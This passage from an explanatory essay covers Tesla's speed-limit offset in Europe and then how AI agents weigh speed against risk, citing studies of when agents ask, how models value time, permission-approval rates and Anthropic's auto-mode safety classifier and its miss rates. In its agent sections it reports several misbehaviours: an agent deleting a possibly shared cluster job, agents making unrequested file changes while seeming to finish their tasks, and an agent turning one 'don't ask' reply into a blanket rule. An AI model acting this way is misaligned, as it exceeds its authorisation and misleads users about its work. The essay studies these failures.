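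According to Just Auto, the Swedish Transport Administration wanted Tesla to remove the system's ability to exceed speed limits, and recommended a vote against EU approval if Tesla didn't. A different agency represents Sweden in the EU committee, and it was still assessing the matter in June. Finland and Norway also raised concerns. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible.

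Germany negotiated a compromise, and on 6 October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla would limit how far its cars can exceed the speed limit to 10%. He also promised to support approval across Europe. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved the change on 3 November. The maximum offset drivers can set fell from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because the German government considered the old name misleading.

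RDW describes the offset as a margin for cases where safety and the flow of traffic require it. Reed and colleagues' conditions would allow a car to exceed the limit for safety, but not merely to smooth the flow of traffic. Under Nilsson's power model, a 10% increase in speed means about 46% more fatal crashes. The old maximum offset of 50% would have meant five times as many, though few drivers can have used it on a motorway.

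The new cap doesn't address the problem Johanna.be found. With an offset of 10%, a car that correctly detects a 30 km/h limit may do 33, but one that mistakes it for 50 may do 55 on the same street. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that a further update in November makes drivers confirm any maximum above the displayed limit, and that the on-screen speed sign pulses red when the car exceeds it. Neither measure helps if the displayed limit is wrong.

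### The legal argument and the vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, argues that the offset is illegal at any size. In September, ETSC (2026) called on governments to reject both the offset and contextual max speed. On 1 December, it used its *Q&A* (2026) to repeat its opposition to EU-wide approval.

SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that UN Regulation 171, the international standard for driver assistance, forbids a preset offset that would make the system exceed the speed limit it has detected. ETSC considers Tesla's setting such an offset, whether the maximum is 50% or 10%. It argues that resetting the offset to zero at each start makes no difference, because the driver can set it again for the whole trip.

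Tesla could answer that Article 39 exists to grant exemptions from rules like this one. The published list of exemptions includes one for exceeding the detected limit, but that request describes the system adjusting its maximum speed to the surrounding traffic. That sounds like contextual max speed, not the percentage offset chosen by the driver. On the published wording, ETSC seems to have the better argument about the offset and a weaker one about contextual max speed. But the details of what RDW granted are not public, so the exemption may be wider than the list suggests.

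ETSC also objects to the procedure, because RDW has not published its test criteria or results and the EU committee meets behind closed doors. As an alternative, ETSC points to a Mercedes-Benz system designed for a newer version of Regulation 171, which needs no exemption.

The committee of national experts may vote on the Dutch request on 15 December 2026. TechCentral.ie notes that the draft agenda lists it "with possible vote", after meetings in June and October ended without one. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Eleven countries had recognised the Dutch approval by the end of November, most recently Italy, but recognition doesn't bind them to vote in favour, as Finland has said publicly. France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands.

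If the committee votes no, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it will lapse too. If it votes yes, the European Commission must start adapting Regulation 171 to the system. That would also affect other manufacturers, because one company's exemption allowing a margin over the limit could become part of the general rule. ETSC knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has rejected.

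### Who sets the weight and who answers for it

Tesla maintains that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, likewise said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", The Straits Times reported in *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

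That rule is reasonable for an offset, since a driver who sets 10% knows the car will speed. It is harder to defend when the car displays a limit of 50 in a 30 zone. Johanna.be compares this to a passenger who keeps telling the driver that the limit is 50. The driver can still look at the signs, but people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods, and a driver who trusts the screen has no obvious reason to intervene.

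The person who answers for the speed is often not the one who chose how to trade it against risk.

| Arrangement | Who sets the trade-off | Who answers for speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's profiles in the US | Tesla defines the profiles and the driver picks one | The driver |
| Speed offset in Europe | The driver, up to a maximum that RDW approved | The driver |
| Contextual max speed in Europe | Tesla's software, guided by how fast others drive | The driver |
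| Authorised self-driving car in the UK | The company, within safety principles set by the government | The company |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that drive themselves without supervision, so it doesn't apply to Tesla's driver assistance. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

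This is a higher standard than average driving. British law already judges careless driving by what a competent and careful driver would do, and it is no defence that most people drive just as badly. Under this standard, a company could not justify driving at 37 km/h in a 30 km/h zone by citing Vias's survey. A policy trained to imitate typical drivers would have to drive more carefully than those drivers do.

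The standard doesn't fully settle whether a car may match traffic, because many careful people drive at 52 in a 50 zone when everyone else does. The Act also requires a self-driving car to be able to travel legally, but defines this as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must therefore decide how low is acceptable.

Drivers have a good claim to choose the settings that mostly affect themselves, such as how gently the car accelerates. Their claim to exceed the limit on a residential street is much weaker, because the people walking there cannot change the settings. A regulator can at least take those people into account, and it can set a different maximum for a motorway than for a street with a school, whereas a single percentage applies to both.

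Only Tesla can correct the speed limit its software uses, whoever sets the maximum. Under the current European rule, the driver pays the fine when that limit is wrong, so Tesla has less reason to fix it than if it paid the fine itself.

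## Speed against risk in language models and software agents

A software agent carries out tasks by editing files, running commands or using someone's accounts. It relies on a language model, a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of it. If a user tells the agent to tidy a folder, it can delete whatever looks like rubbish, or it can first look inside the files or ask about them. Deleting at once is quicker but occasionally destroys something the user needed. People who supervise agents get into the habit of not checking their work, much as drivers who trust the speed limit on a Tesla's screen stop checking the signs.

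### When a question is worth a minute

A simple rule is for an agent to act without asking when the chance of harm multiplied by its size is less than the burden of interrupting the user. Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 10 hours of work. The expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so a question that takes the user a minute is not worth asking. If 100 hours are at stake, the expected loss is 6 minutes, and the question is worth asking. The idea goes back at least to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described an email assistant that decided when to step in and help schedule a meeting.

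The rule assumes that asking always prevents the harm. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for answers that don't help. In its example, a robot that diagnoses a fault correctly with probability *p* has an expected loss of 11 − 10*p* if it acts and 6 − 1.5*p* if it asks first. At 40% accuracy it should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and at 80% it should act (3.0 against 4.8). Acting becomes the better choice above 59% accuracy, or above 24% if the penalty for each question doubles.

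An agent can also be careful without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate penalties to delay, the agent's own searching, interrupting a person and the time that person takes to answer. An agent that can open a file in a second should usually do that before it interrupts anybody. Another option is to state an assumption and carry on, which works well if the user can easily undo the result.

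The probability in the rule is usually a guess. If the chance of destroying the 10 hours of work is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between 4 seconds and 6 minutes, and the rule doesn't settle whether the agent should ask first. The rule also uses only the average loss. An agent that makes 700 deletions without asking, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, spares the user 700 minutes of questions for an average loss of 420 minutes. But there is about an even chance that the user loses 10 hours of work at least once, and some users would rather answer the questions than take that risk.

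When colleagues share a database, an agent's shortcut may save one person a minute but lose someone else's work. There are also actions an agent should not take without permission, however low the risk. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a risk of authorisation, not capability, because users rarely list what is off limits.

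Developers therefore add constraints, much as Gerdes and Thornton did for cars. Under the instructions in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an agent may edit local files and run tests freely but must ask before deleting files, sending messages or changing shared systems. The agent doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm to follow these rules, but it will sometimes ask unnecessarily, such as before deleting a worthless file.

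### How language models price time and risk

An agent that applies the rule needs information about how much its user values an hour and dislikes a risk. Users seldom provide it, so the model uses its own defaults, which several studies have measured.

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 driving routes that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. The prompts described travellers of different incomes, ages, sexes and education levels, on different kinds of trip. When the routes were the same as those shown to people in an earlier study, the model's rankings implied an average value of $7.92 for an hour of travel time, within the range of human estimates, which was $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. The value was higher for business trips than for leisure trips. But raising the traveller's wage from $15 to $50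 an hour increased it by only 30%, a weaker response than people show.

The close match also depends on the tolls offered. When the researchers raised them, the model's value of time rose too. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip, their regression estimates the value of an hour at about $8 with the original tolls and about $43 with the highest ones. People's answers also shift in this direction, so the model may be copying a human habit. Even so, an agent could not take one figure from such a test and use it everywhere.

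Other models differ far more. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide, for a user with nothing else to do that day, whether to accept money for a delayed appointment. The table gives the payment at which each model accepted an hour's wait half the time, first with the standard wording and then with the user asking in the first person.

| Model | Standard wording | First person |
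|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

GPT-4o priced an hour higher than DeepSeek did under one wording and lower under the other. Llama and Gemini would accept about €1 for waits of up to five hours. Some models refused money for waiting zero minutes, apparently because they treated the offer as suspicious.

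Newer models put different prices on time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) put a similar offer to GPT-5.4 Mini, Mistral Large 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, changing only the user's country. Across three wordings, GLM-5.2 valued an hour of a European's time at about $6.30 and an hour of an African's at $1.10. Under one wording, but not the other two, Mistral Large 3 gave all 193 countries the same value of $25, the highest amount on offer. For DeepSeek and GLM, differences in average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries. Economists often value time by income too, but an agent that did so would make people in poor countries wait for less money, much as Goodall's imagined car would pass closer to pedestrians in poor districts.

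Language models rank risky options more consistently than they judge how much better one is than another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and different spreads. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All were averse to risk, though the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold. They seldom contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. However, reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third one changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another. An agent needs more than a ranking to judge whether a possible loss is large enough to justify taking a minute to ask.

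A model may act boldly because it tolerates risk or because it underestimates it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these causes by having six models and 100 people first rate the danger of a situation and then choose how cautiously to act. The tasks were flying a drone, sorting hospital patients by urgency and investing money. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes also varied less than people's, so a single model would suit some users badly.

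Whether models are more cautious than people depends on the test. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models, one of them o1-mini, were more risk-averse than survey respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong. But *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), which used a game, found that GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought risk.

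### Whether agents know when to ask

*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked for clarification when users left constraints unstated, such as which data the agent could open, and that they broke those constraints more often as a result. The paper recommends that users state limits before handing over a task, but this gives work back to users who hoped to save time.

Training can help agents decide when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that asked about everything would score 100% on that measure, so the paper also tested whether the agent could tell vague instructions from complete ones. It was right 84% of the time. This test measures only whether information is missing, but the act-or-ask rule also depends on how much the missing information matters.

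Coding agents also make changes nobody asked for. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and created unrequested scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. An extra script is usually harmless, but the agents often appeared to have completed their tasks, so a user who looked only at the result would miss the extra changes.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible answer. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to delete a to-do file and, when it asks for confirmation, replies "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation, which turns the user's judgement about one small chore into a rule for every task. The rule then also covers a later request to cancel a duplicate appointment, even though the slot becomes available to others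 immediately and the agent could compare the two records first.

The timing of questions matters too. Many agents work through a long task and let the user check only at the end, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated which intermediate checks would save the most time overall. In an experiment with 48 people, checking at those points cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of them preferred it to a single check at the end.

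### Approving almost everything

An agent's request for permission protects the user only if the user reads it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic account. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience.

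A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

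These figures lower the estimated value of asking the user a question. With a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 100 hours, asking is worth 6 minutes if the user always catches the mistake. It is worth about 49 seconds if the user catches it 13.6% of the time, and 18 seconds at 5%. A reflexive click takes less than 18 seconds, so asking may still save time on average, but each unnecessary question probably makes the user less likely to read the next. People do seem to engage with larger questions, since users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

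In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode a second program, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. But the testers had no work to lose, and might have read more carefully on a real project. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

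The classifier also has to trade speed against risk. In its original version, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of real cases. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 800 wrong blocks but let through about one more dangerous action. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the classifier usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

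### Describing a sensible trade-off and acting on it

Text could teach a machine why people take risks, whereas a recording of driving shows only that a driver kept a short gap. People who write about losing a thesis because they skipped a backup usually make clear that they cared about the thesis and misjudged the risk. Writing is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies in principle, but text at least contains people's own accounts of which choices were mistakes.

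Implicit trade-offs are hard to learn from text because people don't put them into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed their preferences to an AI model, Claude, more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they struggled to describe what they wanted. Many did not realise that their choices were more accurate, and relied on written instructions. Text is also a skewed sample, since people write more about disasters than about uneventful deletions, and condemn in writing some trades that they make every day. GPT-4o's plausible price for an hour may come from economists' estimates in its training text. If so, the model can report how people value time, but may or may not apply that value when it works for someone.

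Most of the pricing studies also present the trade-off to the model and ask for an answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a task first has to notice that there is a decision to make. Anthropic's classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocked 83% of the 52 dangerous actions, all of which Claude had attempted while trying to be helpful. So a model may recognise a bad trade when its only job is to look for one, yet make that trade while pursuing a goal. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier has a written list of things to block.

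Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this gap in a small maze where gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated where the model "believed" it was from its internal activity, and inferred how it valued each position from 3,194 moves. They then measured how much worse each move was, by those values, than the best move given that belief. Letting the model reason before moving cut this loss by about 43%, even though the estimated belief became less precise.

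The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from errors in those values. The clearest evidence doesn't depend on them. In three of the failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.
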